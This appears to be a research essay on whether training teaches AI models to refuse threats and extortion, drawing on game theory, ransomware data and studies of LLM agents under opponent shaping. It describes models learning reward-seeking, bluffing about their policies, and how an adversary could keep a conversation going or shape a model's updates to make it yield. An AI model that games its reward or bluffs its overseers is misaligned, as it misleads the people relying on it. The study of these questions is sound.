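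Value-based RL methods have the same problem. They estimate the average reward that follows each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied how these methods behave when what happens can depend on a prediction of the agent's policy. A policy is called ratifiable if it only chooses actions that are optimal given that the agent has that policy. Bell and colleagues proved that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, though in some cases a learner normally cannot converge to it and so never settles. They also proved that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. Once a threat has arrived, yielding is worth −10 and refusing −30 whatever the threatener predicted, so always refusing isn't ratifiable. A value-based learner that keeps meeting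 even occasional threats therefore can't settle on refusing them.

### How training could count deterrence

The simplest remedy is a longer episode. Suppose an episode has ten rounds with the same threatener, who gives up for good after one refusal. A model that yields every time loses 100 in reward, while one that refuses at the start loses 30. Refusing is better whenever the episode has more than three rounds. If the threatener gave up only after three refusals, the model would lose 90 by refusing, so the episode would need more than nine rounds. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes RL as centrally long-term, since agents act on cumulative future rewards instead of immediate gains. In this setting, agents count future rewards only up to the end of the episode. With two rounds left, a model loses 30 by refusing and 20 by yielding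 twice, so a model that can tell when an episode is about to end may learn to refuse early and yield late. A threatener who knew this would wait until the last rounds to make threats.

Even in a long episode, the threatener also has to adapt before the episode ends. If the threatener takes a thousand rounds to notice that the target doesn't give in, a ten-round episode contains only the harm from refusing and none of the benefit. But an adaptive opponent can also learn to exploit the model, as has happened to some trained agents.

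If the model can announce its policy at the start of an episode, part of the deterrence effect occurs within that episode. When the model says "I never pay" and no threat follows, the program can reward the announcement. But the program would still reward paying whenever a threat did come. The model might therefore learn to bluff, and the announcement would stop deterring threateners once they found out.

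The third remedy is to select among whole policies. A developer could deploy several versions of a model for a month each and keep the one with the lowest total losses, which would reflect the threats each version deterred. If threats fall as 1 − *r*, a version that refuses 20% of the time loses 11.2 on average and one that refuses 90% of the time loses 2.8, so the developer would keep the second. This works even when the deterrence effect is a sudden drop, because one version's refusal rate may be below the threshold and another's above it. The drawback is that a month of deployment gives only one noisy measurement per version, whereas the naive method gets a training signal from every reply.

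Natural selection works on whole policies too. In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach, in which people act on their preferences, and the preferences of those who do better spread more. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) uses this approach to explain why people retaliate against those who harm them even when retaliating can no longer prevent the damage. In its model, mutants with an incentive to retaliate reproduce more.

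This generally requires other people to recognise the preference at least some of the time. If threateners can see who always refuses, refusers lose nothing and yielders lose 10, so refusal spreads. If threateners can't tell refusers from yielders, they threaten both equally often. A refuser then loses 30 per threat and a yielder loses 10, so refusal dies out, even though everyone would be better off if everyone refused.

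A widely used model should do fairly well on this count, since threateners can learn about every copy by watching or testing one. But training doesn't automatically reward a copy for protecting the others when it refuses a threat, because the reward for that episode reflects only that copy's own loss.

### Which side learns first

In a real population, threateners and targets learn at the same time, and the result can depend on which side changes first. Economists worked this out for the ultimatum game in the 1990s. In this game, a proposer offers a way to divide a sum of money, and a responder either accepts or refuses, in which case both get nothing. As with a threat, refusing a low offer once it has arrived leaves the responder worse off than accepting, but a responder known to refuse gets better offers. The standard prediction for self-interested players, called the subgame-perfect equilibrium,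 is that responders accept anything and proposers offer next to nothing.

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, used a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each player has a number for each strategy, called a propensity, and plays the strategy with probability equal to its share of the player's total propensity. After each round, the player adds what they earned to the propensity of the strategy they used.

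In one version, the players divide 10 units, the proposer demands between 1 and 9, and each responder has a highest demand they will accept. If responders start out evenly spread over the nine possible limits, a demand of 9 earns the proposer 1 on average and a demand of 5 earns 2.8. Proposers therefore learn quickly to avoid extreme demands. Responders learn to accept them slowly, because accepting a demand of 9 adds only 1 to their propensity to accept it again. Once proposers stop making such demands, responders get little further practice at accepting them.

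Roth and Erev compared this rule with the behaviour of people who played ten rounds against different opponents in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. In every country, the most common demand in the first round was half the money, and after ten rounds it was still between 50% and 60%. In a market game with a similarly lopsided equilibrium, play reached it in all four countries. The learning rule reproduced both patterns. In the ultimatum game, the rule's results depended on the starting propensities, and even the version most likely to reach the standard prediction stayed far from it for a very long time. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* cautions that other learning rules may reproduce the same human behaviour, so a good fit doesn't show that people learn this way.

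Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, studied large populations in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how much better than average it does. When they started every strategy at equal frequency, with 40 units to divide, proposers settled on offering 9. (Gale and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact number.) They then solved a smaller game with only a high offer, which responders always accept, and a low one. If *x* is the share of high offers and *y* the share of responders who would accept a low one, *y* grows at the rate

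*y*(1 − *y*)(1 − *x*).

The last factor is the share of low offers. As low offers disappear, so does the pressure to accept them.

The threat game has the same feature, since targets can't learn to yield to threats that are never made. But targets learn to yield much faster than responders learn to accept bad offers, because a target who refuses a threat loses an extra 20, while a responder who refuses a tiny offer loses almost nothing.

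Under the equations of Gale and colleagues, the outcome of the threat game depends on how common threats are at the start and how fast each side learns. When targets initially refuse 90% of threats and both sides learn at the same speed, threats die out before targets learn to yield only if fewer than about 14% of threateners start out making threats. If threateners learn ten times as fast, the limit rises to about 78%. (If *r* is the share of threats refused, *t* is the share of threateners making threats, and threateners learn *k* times as fast as targets, then *r*²(1 − *r*)/(1 − *t*)^(4/*k*) stays constant. Threats die out if *r* starts above 2/3 and this quantity starts below 4/27.) A model that is rarely updated, facing criminals who change tactics every week, is therefore in a much better position than one that updates after every threat.

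### What happens to refusal when the threats have stopped

Once a model successfully deters threats, it rarely faces them, so rewards for handling them neither weaken nor maintain its habit of refusing. Anything else that changes the model may then move *r* without those rewards correcting it.

Gale and colleagues modelled such disturbances by assuming that a few players on each side misread the game and choose at random. Responders then keep learning to accept from occasional low offers, while their own random choices push them towards an even split between accepting and refusing. In the paper's two-offer game, high offers can persist only if the responders' random variation is at least about 5.8 times as strong as the proposers'. Gale and colleagues think responders may well vary more, because people pay less attention when little is at stake.

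Even that wouldn't help in the threat game. Gale and colleagues point out that if an accepted low offer paid the proposer 5 instead of 3, an even split among responders would no longer discourage low offers, and high offers would disappear however noisy the responders were. An even split is also too little in the threat game, where a target has to refuse two thirds of threats to discourage them and random drift leads to refusing only half. Refusal would survive only if the noise favoured refusing.

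For a language model, the main disturbance is training on everything else. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call a trait a hitchhiker if RL makes it more or less common although the reward doesn't target it. They show that the change in any trait visible in a model's outputs follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in the average trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

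Here *s* measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and *ω* is the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance of *s* and *ω*, which is positive if the outputs that became more likely tend to show the trait.

Suppose a model refuses 70% of threats, and a round of training on customer complaints, none of which contain threats, has the side effect of making each yielding reply to a threat 1.1 times as likely. The covariance is −0.03, so the refusal rate *r* drops to 0.67, still just high enough to deter threats. A second such round lowers *r* to 0.637, which is too low to deter them, and the model's average result in the threat game drops from 0 to −22.7. Training that rewarded persistence could just as well raise *r*.

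Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that solved arithmetic problems while a hint suggested an answer. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The equation closely matched the measured changes in how much wrong hints swayed the model. In a separate simulation, a trait that went along with high-quality answers spread even though the reward ignored it, while a trait that never showed in the outputs could not spread. The equation is more useful for monitoring than for forecasting, because *ω* can be calculated only after the update. A developer could use it to check whether a round of training had weakened refusal, but only if the test prompts included some threats.

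*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study one such trait, reward-seeking, in which an AI model works out what earns reward and does that. In the toy model, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking take over even if it was very unlikely at the start.

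If that happens, a model's response to threats may no longer depend on how many threats it saw in training. Faced with a new kind of threat, a reward-seeking model would consider how someone is likely to score its reply. It would probably yield if it expected the score to depend on the money saved in that episode, and refuse if it expected the score to reward refusal.

### Rewarding refusal itself

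A developer can have a person or another model read the reply and reward the refusal directly, instead of rewarding outcomes. If the model also loses reward for the harm it suffers, a bonus of more than 20 per refusal makes refusing the better choice after a threat has arrived. Schwarz's proud person had to place the same value on not giving in.

A suitable bonus for refusing can even replace the deterrence effect that the naive update leaves out. When the chance of a threat is 1 − *r*, a bonus of (10 + 20*r*)/(1 − *r*) per refusal gives exactly the true slope. This is about 51 at *r* = 0.575 and 280 at *r* = 0.9. The bonus grows because threats become rarer as *r* rises, so the bonus for each refusal has to account for more deterred threats. The developer has to know how threateners respond to set the bonus correctly. A flat bonus of, say, 25 would teach refusal even where most threateners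 never adapt and refusing is a mistake.

Using a careful grader doesn't settle the dispute about whether to refuse once a threat has arrived, because the grader also needs a view about what makes a reply good. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise their score from an overseer who rewards them according to expected value. Either the agent's own decision theory or the one the overseer uses to evaluate actions can determine the agent's behaviour, depending on the situation. A grader who considers only what a reply causes will prefer paying the blackmailer, for the reasons Schwarz gives, but one who evaluates the policy behind the reply may prefer refusing.

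There is some evidence that rewarding conduct can have broad effects. OpenAI used RL on realistic scenarios to train beneficial traits and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks. The improvements extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure, as a policy of refusing threats would also have to.

What a model learns from such a bonus may differ from what the developer intended. In another of Geodesic's examples, two internal motives lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Both earn the same reward, so whichever was more common at the start comes to dominate. A model that refuses blackmail because it understands deterrence and one that refuses because it dislikes being told what to do would earn the same bonus on a training set of blackmail notes. Only the first would later accept a tough but fair price. Adding hard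 bargains to the training set, and rewarding compromise in them, would make the first motive earn more than the second. Without them, the result depends on which motive the model had already learned from human writing.

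## How people answer coercion, and whether base models reproduce it

A model learns habits from human writing before reinforcement learning begins. How it responds to threats at that stage depends on how people respond to them, and on which of those responses people wrote down.

### Ransomware victims

Some of the best records concern ransomware. The attacker locks an organisation's files, steals copies, or does both, and then demands money for the key or for a promise not to publish. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) combines reports to the Dutch police with the files of a firm that helps victims respond to attacks. After duplicates, failed attacks and attacks on individuals were removed, 481 cases remained from 2019 to the start of 2023. The victim paid in 119 of them (24.7%), so the refusal rate *r* was about 0.75.

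More recent figures differ widely. Verizon's 2026 report found that nearly 70% of victims did not pay, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases for victims, reported that when the attacker had only stolen data, 15% of its clients paid in the second quarter of 2026 (*Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, 2026) and slightly over 20% in the third (*The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails*, 2026). The security company Proofpoint found that 54% of victims worldwide and 58% in Britain paid, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026).

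Much of the disagreement probably arises because the sources count different victims. Coveware, for example, sees only the victims who hire it. Meurs and colleagues note that estimates of the share of businesses hit by ransomware range from around 1% to 60% across studies. Their own payment rate probably deserves the most weight because they could examine individual cases, but only about 40% of Dutch attacks are reported to the police.

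In the threat game, a target known to refuse 75% of the time would receive no threats. A threat breaks even when the refusal rate *r* equals the threatener's gain from success divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from failure, which was 10/15 in the game. Ransomware gangs carry on because they lose so little when a victim refuses. The median payment in Coveware's third-quarter cases was $400,000. If publishing a victim's files costs a gang, say, $1,000 in time and risk, the break-even refusal rate is 99.75%. Breaking in costs money too, but if four victims in five refuse and the fifth pays the median, the gang still takes in an average of $80,000 per attack.

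A model that copied these victims perfectly would therefore refuse most demands and keep receiving them. Refusal may still affect which threats people make. Coveware expects some gangs to return to simpler attacks, partly because fewer victims now pay to keep stolen data private.

### Why victims refuse

Backups make the biggest measured difference to whether victims pay. The University of Twente described earlier research by Meurs and others in which victims who could restore their files from backups were up to 27.4 times less likely to pay. In the 481 Dutch cases, victims with working backups were also much less likely to start negotiating. Insurance had no detectable effect on whether victims paid.

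Distrust also leads some people to refuse. In *Negotiating, Paying, and Reporting After Ransomware Victimisation*, most respondents had not paid, partly because they doubted that they would get their files back and partly for ethical reasons. Attackers seem to keep promises to unlock files more reliably than promises to delete stolen data. Of the 119 Dutch victims who paid, only three never received a key, though at least nine faced a further demand. But when police took down the gang LockBit in 2024, they discovered that it had kept the data of victims who had paid.

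Most of these reasons have little to do with deterrence. A victim with good backups refuses because the threatened harm is small. In the threat game, this would be like raising the payoff for refusing from −30 to −5, after which even Schwarz would refuse. A victim who distrusts the gang refuses because they expect to get nothing for paying. Only victims who refuse on principle have anything like the policy a developer would want, and the case files don't show how many there are.

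A model trained on such cases could learn to refuse when it has a backup and to pay when it doesn't. That is sensible for a single victim, but it gives attackers a reason to destroy backups, which ransomware gangs already try to do during an attack.

Meurs and colleagues analysed 237 chats between victims and 23 gangs, which the gangs had published. None of the 43 victims whose chats ended within ten messages paid, compared with about 45% of the 85 whose chats went past fifty. Continuing to talk may weaken a victim's resolve, but people who intend to pay also have more to talk about. (In the Dutch cases, negotiations that lasted more days ended in payment less often, so the length of a negotiation doesn't have a simple effect.) Whatever the cause, if a text predictor has learned from chats like these, it should be more likely to write a victim who pays once a negotiation reaches sixty messages.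 A gang could therefore lower *r* by keeping the conversation going.

### Governments facing kidnappers and hostile states

The United States and Britain have long had stated policies against making concessions to terrorist kidnappers. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they gave in, using a statistical model that lets the underlying rate of kidnapping change abruptly at certain dates. Kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

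This is fairly direct evidence of a deterrence effect, although countries choose their own policies, and those that give in may also attract kidnappers for other reasons. Some researchers have looked for such an effect and found no convincing evidence of it.

Even if the estimates are right, the effect may be too small to justify refusing. If a country that always refused avoided the whole increase of 64% to 87%, refusing would cut kidnappings by 39% to 47%. In the threat game, where refusing is three times as bad as yielding, it had to prevent two thirds of threats to be worthwhile. With the effect that Brandt and colleagues estimate, refusing is worthwhile only if it is less than about 1.6 to 1.9 times as bad as giving in. A government might well think refusing meets that condition, since a ransom can also fund the next attack.

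*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) presents a dataset of more than 200 threats in which one state demanded that another do something, rather than warning it not to act. Later analyses of the data put the success rate at about 30%, which is close to the share of ransomware victims who pay. These analyses counted a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

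The resemblance may come partly from the definition of refusal, which includes states that met half of the demands. Some challengers may also have been willing to fight anyway, which would make their threats warnings in Schelling's sense. States with nuclear weapons had no more success than others. One explanation is that carrying out a nuclear threat would hurt the threatening state too much for the target to believe it. The finding fits the threat game, where refusing is the better reply to a threat that the threatener probably won't carry out.

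### What gets written down

A model learns from text about threats, which may not reflect how people actually responded to them. Some payments leave no public record because the victim paid for secrecy. According to Coveware, chat logs leaked in 2026 from a gang called the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases quiet. Australia's Department of Home Affairs (2024) called ransomware "significantly under-reported". Australia later required businesses with a turnover above $3 million to report any ransom they paid. At least 75 reported paying in the first eight months, according to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups*, even though the government's cyber security agency advises against it. Most payments stay private, so the agency's public advice probably appears in training text far more often than accounts of payments do.

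The idea that fiction leans towards defiance is still a guess. Testing it would mean collecting scenes in which someone is threatened and counting how often that person defies the threat.

People also predict their own behaviour too favourably. In *Negotiating, Paying, and Reporting After Ransomware Victimisation*, most people who had never been attacked said they would contact the police in a hypothetical ransomware attack, but fewer than one in three real victims had done so. The gap between what people say and do about paying a ransom could be larger or smaller.

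The published chats allow a rough comparison between text and conduct. The payments in the tables of Meurs and colleagues add up to 53 out of 237, or 22%, close to the 24.7% in the Dutch case files. But the rate in the chats should be higher than in the case files, because the chats leave out victims who never wrote to the gang, and hardly any of those would have paid. The published chats may therefore over-represent refusals, perhaps because gangs have more reason to embarrass victims who didn't pay. The chats also come from many countries and from later years, and they make up a tiny part of a model's training text. A proper measurement, which Meurs and colleagues did not set out to make, would count refusals in a large sample of training text and compare them with case files on similar threats.

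If refusals are indeed overrepresented in text, a base model might refuse more often than people do. Whether that would deter anyone depends on how much the threatener has to lose by making threats. To deter a ransomware gang, the model would have to refuse almost every time.

### Refusing offers in the ultimatum game

Laboratory evidence comes mostly from the ultimatum game, where refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people often refuse offers below about 30% of the total.

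An ultimatum offer is only partly like a threat. A responder who refuses an offer ends up where they were before it, while someone who refuses a threat may end up much worse off. The responder is also the one who inflicts the damage, by destroying the proposer's share. The game therefore measures whether people will give up money to punish someone, which doesn't show whether they would refuse a threat and risk being punished themselves, though some people may be willing to do both.

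Two studies from 2024 put language models in this game. The models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, described each model's behaviour with a formula that economists use for people. A responder who is offered *x* out of 10, where *x* is less than half, values the offer at

*x* − *α*(10 − 2*x*).

*α* measures envy, meaning how much the responder minds getting less than the proposer. The responder refuses any offer whose value in the formula is below zero, so with *α* = 0.75 they refuse anything under 3. Ross and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times in each of 56 settings. Most models had a lower *α* than people, meaning they accepted lower offers. Llama 2 13B refused every offer. That looks more like a failure to understand the game than envy, because under this formula a responder accepts half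 however high *α* is.

Albayaydh and Zhao later summarised this literature in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026). They report that models refuse low offers unless told to act as purely rational maximisers, and that the results vary with the model and the prompt. This is compatible with Ross and colleagues' finding, since a model can refuse some low offers and still refuse fewer than people do.

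Coletta and colleagues compared imitation with reward. For each possible offer, they asked GPT-4 ten times to continue a story in which John offers Jerry part of $10. One version of the prompt told GPT-4 to impersonate "a human called Jerry", and the other told it to impersonate a Jerry who cares a lot about fairness. They then trained a small neural network to play the responder, Jerry's role, against a proposer that learned from the money it earned.

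When the responder learned only from its own earnings, it came to accept any split and the proposer learned to make unfair offers, as the theory of naive learners would suggest. When the responder instead imitated GPT-4's answers for the ordinary Jerry, it refused offers below $2, so the proposer settled on offering $2. When it imitated the answers for the fair-minded Jerry, the two settled on a roughly even split. Imitation thus taught the responder to refuse low offers at its own expense, which rewards alone did not.

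But a few words about fairness changed the outcome from $2 to about $5, which is evidence against a fixed disposition. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found more extreme sensitivity when they gave models emotional prompts before asking them to choose between gambles and sure gains. Fear makes people more cautious, but a prompt to feel mildly afraid made the models refuse to gamble at all, however good the odds. In one illustration, the model works out that it should take the gamble and then declines because the user wants it to show fear.

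Tak and colleagues also altered the internal activity of a small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, to represent fear directly. The effect was more like the one seen in people, since the model's choices still depended on the odds, but it was weaker and less reliable. Neither method showed that the model had a fearful or brave character of its own. A model prompted to play a character who refuses threats may likewise only be playing a role, which the next prompt can change.

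### Base models compared with their post-trained versions

All of the models in those ultimatum-game studies had been through post-training, or at least followed instructions as if they had. Finding out what pretraining alone teaches requires testing base models. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested 120 base models and a post-trained version of each.

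The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in games lasting several rounds. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value each round. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price, and either could leave to trade with someone else. In persuasion, a buyer decided whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale. The rest were repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The people were playing against language models, mostly without knowing it.

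Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the history up to a decision, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject". They compared the models in each pair by how closely these probabilities correlated with what people did. The base model matched people more closely in 213 of 235 comparisons and had a clear lead in all four kinds of game. When both models received the same prompt, the base model still did better about five times as often as its counterpart, so prompt formatting doesn't explain the result. The base model's advantage also grew with model size.

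In the first round, however, the post-trained models predicted people better, by 61 to 32 in bargaining and by smaller margins in negotiation and persuasion. From the second round on, the base models won the bargaining comparisons 82 to 4. Post-trained models also did better on games played only once, by 57 to 14, and on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training rewards models for conduct that people approve of, which helps them predict simple, isolated choices but not what people do once they have started to bluff and retaliate.

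If the pattern carries over to threats, base models should be better at predicting how people respond to an extortionist who has already made demands of them, and post-trained models may be better at predicting how people respond to a first ransom note, which corresponds to a first round.

However, a correlation can't show whether a model refuses as often as people do. Suppose people refuse 80% of insulting offers and 20% of decent ones. A model that gave refusal probabilities of 40% and 10% would have the same correlation as one that matched both figures, even though it refused half as often. The study therefore supports the idea that base models learn *when* people refuse, but it provides much less evidence about the level of *r*, which is what a threatener cares about.

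The result also depends on which comparisons were kept. Shapira and colleagues dropped about half of the 480 possible comparisons (120 pairs of models in four kinds of game). They excluded a pair if either model gave too little probability to the permitted answers, or if neither model predicted people even moderately well. When the prompt ended in looser wording instead of a rigid answer format, the probability that base models gave to the permitted answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. An agent would reply to a blackmailer in free text, and it is harder to say what a base model would do there.

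How post-training changes *r* depends on which replies raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues cite a standard result for a common kind of reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point. The best policy multiplies the original odds of one reply over another by *e*^(*d*/*β*), where *d* is the difference in their reward scores and *β* sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that starting point. If a base model refuses 60% of threats, its refusal rate rises to 80% when raters score refusing higher by *β*, and falls to 36% when they score yielding higher by the same amount. Raters who reward firmness would take this model past the threshold of the threat game, while raters who reward agreeableness would take it well below. Albayaydh and Zhao consider agreeableness a real risk because a model trained to please people has an incentive to concede too early in a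 negotiation.

Nobody in the games of Shapira and colleagues declares an intention to harm anyone, and the ultimatum-game studies don't test how base models respond to threats either. This leaves a major gap, because the argument about pretraining depends on how often base models refuse threats. Researchers could measure this without much difficulty. They could take real extortion cases that are too recent to appear in a model's training text, cut each one off just before the victim's reply, and have the base model write many continuations. They would need to read whole replies and compare the model's refusal rate with the victims'. They could then remove a backup from the story, reword the demand or add fifty messages of haggling to see how easily a threatener could change the model's answer.

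## Experiments with agents trained by reward against coercive opponents

Researchers have trained many agents by reward against opponents that try to force concessions from them. Most of these experiments use repeated games with two possible moves and no messages between players. They test the theory of naive learners fairly directly, but they are weaker evidence of how a language model would answer a ransom note.

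### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. In any single round, a player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. But when the same players meet many times, each can make its cooperation depend on what the other did in earlier rounds.

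Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could enforce an unfair share of the gains. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that could. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, describe the extortionate kind, which makes the two players' long-run averages satisfy

extorter's average − 1 = *χ* × (opponent's average − 1),

whatever the opponent does. The 1 is what each player gets when both defect, and *χ* sets how many times larger the extorter's gain is than the opponent's.

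With these payoffs and *χ* = 2, one such strategy cooperates with probability 5/7 after the opponent cooperates and never after the opponent defects. The opponent averages 2.14 per round by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting, so cooperating is its best reply. When the opponent always cooperates, the extorter averages 3.29, more than the 3 it would get if both always cooperated.

As with a threat, the extorter punishes refusal in a way that also hurts itself. But the punishment is mild, because an opponent that refuses by defecting still gets a payoff of 1. It loses only the possible gains from cooperating, as in the ultimatum game.

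In an abstract quoted in the blog post *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Press and Dyson conclude that a player who merely adapts does best to give in to the extorter. Only a player with a "theory of mind" about the opponent can do better, and the game then becomes an ultimatum game. Such a player can hold out, expecting the extorter to eventually ask for less.

People sometimes resist extortion and sometimes give in to it. Chen and Fu cite experiments in which people cooperated significantly less with extortionate computer programs, which left both sides worse off. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that when people knew they were playing a computer and the game went on long enough, they eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. One likely reason is that refusing to cooperate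 cannot change a fixed program's strategy.

### Opponents that plan around a learner's updates

An extorter of this kind follows a fixed strategy, whereas an agent that uses opponent shaping learns how to influence what the other agent learns. The first well-known method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (2018), calculates how the opponent's next few updates would respond to the agent's own policy. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (2022) instead lets the opponent keep updating between games, treats the series of games as one long game, and maximises the total reward.

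Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explained why these methods sometimes lead to cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that took its opponent's learning into account learned to extort a naive learner, even if it started out always defecting. When two such extorters then trained against each other, they ended up cooperating. A group of only learning-aware agents kept defecting, but a group that also included naive learners reached cooperation. The naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to try something other than defecting, and extortion stopped being a good strategy once those agents also faced other extorters.

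Agents using the 2018 method did worse when both looked many steps ahead. Each tried to extort the other, and both earned little. This resembles Schelling's worry about two parties who commit themselves at the same time.

Meulemans and colleagues also used a game in which two players pick apples that grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Either player can clean the river or "zap" the other player, which freezes them for a while. Learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. The naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods, so a learner that gives in to a shaper doesn't necessarily end up worse off.

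### A language model that learned to swerve

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied these methods to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a post-trained model with about two billion parameters, and each made its move by producing a single token. Both learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. The learner updated after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after every five games. The shaper also received a running count of the outcomes in those five games, which gave it indirect evidence of how the learner was changing.

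Chicken is the closest of their games to a threat. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Both get 2 if both swerve and −5 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. A driver who expects the other to go straight does better by swerving, which corresponds to yielding to a threat. But a driver known to go straight gives the other a reason to swerve.

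Two naive learners averaged 2.00 each a round over ten runs, but only because each side won equally often. In every run, one player ended up with about 3 a round and the other with about 1, so they hadn't learned to share the road. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 2.98 a round over five runs and the remaining learner earned 1.01, so the learner was yielding almost every time.

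Garcia Segura and colleagues then varied how likely the learner was to swerve at the start. They only had to change the letters that stood for the two moves, because the model already favoured some letters over others.

| Learner's initial chance of swerving | Shaper's reward per round | Learner's reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| about 0.5 | 2.99 | 1.01 |
| about 0.25 | 2.95 | 1.05 |

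The last learner started out swerving only 11% of the time after a crash, but it still ended up yielding.

These learners should have been firm enough to deter an opponent that cared only about the next round. If *r* is the learner's chance of going straight, its opponent expects 3 − 8*r* from going straight and 2 − *r* from swerving, so going straight is better only if *r* is below 1/7. All three learners started above that on average. But a patient shaper can still gain by going straight, despite the early crashes. Against a learner with *r* = 0.75, it gets 4.25 less a round by going straight than by swerving. Once the learner gives in and swerves, though, the shaper gets 3 a round, instead of the 1 it would get from a learner that always went straight.

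This result seems to contradict the theoretical claim that a learner's starting policy can decide whether it ends up refusing or yielding. Another experiment in the paper helps reconcile the two. Two naive learners played Chicken, and one of them also saw a count of the outcomes so far in the current game. With the original letters for the moves, that player won four runs out of five. With different letters for its opponent's moves, which changed the opponent's starting policy, the player with the count lost all five. So the starting policy decided the outcome between two naive learners, but not against a shaper.

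In the earlier model, threateners looked at the target's current *r* and gave up if it was too high, whereas a shaper responds to what *r* will become after more training. A high starting *r* therefore protects a model only if the model's experience with threateners doesn't lower it. Many deployed models don't update after each conversation, which limits this risk, but a developer who later trained a model on its dealings with strangers would give those strangers a chance to shape it.

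In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended up defecting and got 1 each per round. Against a shaper, the learner kept cooperating while the shaper defected almost all the time, so the shaper got 3.96 per round and the learner got 0.10. This goes beyond extortion, because the learner would have got at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the learner cooperating, and finally cut it further. By then the learner may have been defecting too rarely to discover that defecting gave a higher reward. If so, a model that has learned to yield may keep yielding even after yielding stops being the better choice.

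The results mostly held when the prompt changed. With the payoffs in a table, the shaper earned 3.50 in the prisoner's dilemma, though with the moves listed in reverse order, one of five Chicken runs ended with both players swerving. Garcia Segura and colleagues tuned the shaper's training settings separately for different games and opponents, which a real threatener might not be able to do. They also used only one small model, and because each move was a single token, neither side could explain, bluff or threaten.

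### Predictors that learn to extort each other

A language model can also adapt within a conversation, without any change to its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this kind of adaptation is enough to make an agent vulnerable to extortion.

Their agents were tiny compared with language models, but one kind learned in two stages similar to theirs. A neural network first learned to predict 200,000 games of the prisoner's dilemma, each 100 rounds long, between players with randomly chosen habits. The agent then used the network to simulate the next 15 rounds before each move. It multiplied the predicted probability of each possible move by *e*^(*βQ*), where *Q* is the total reward in the simulation and *β* sets how much reward counts. This has the same form as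 the earlier formula for how raters' preferences change a base model. After the agent had played many games this way, a new network learned to predict those games along with the old ones, and the cycle repeated.

Weis and colleagues broke the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent only against random players. It learned to work out within a single game what sort of player it faced, and to switch to the best reply.
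2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which gave in because cooperating had become its best reply.
3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced the cooperation until both cooperated most of the time.

Agents played half their games with random players and half with another learner, without knowing which they faced. They were under all of these pressures at once and also learned to cooperate.

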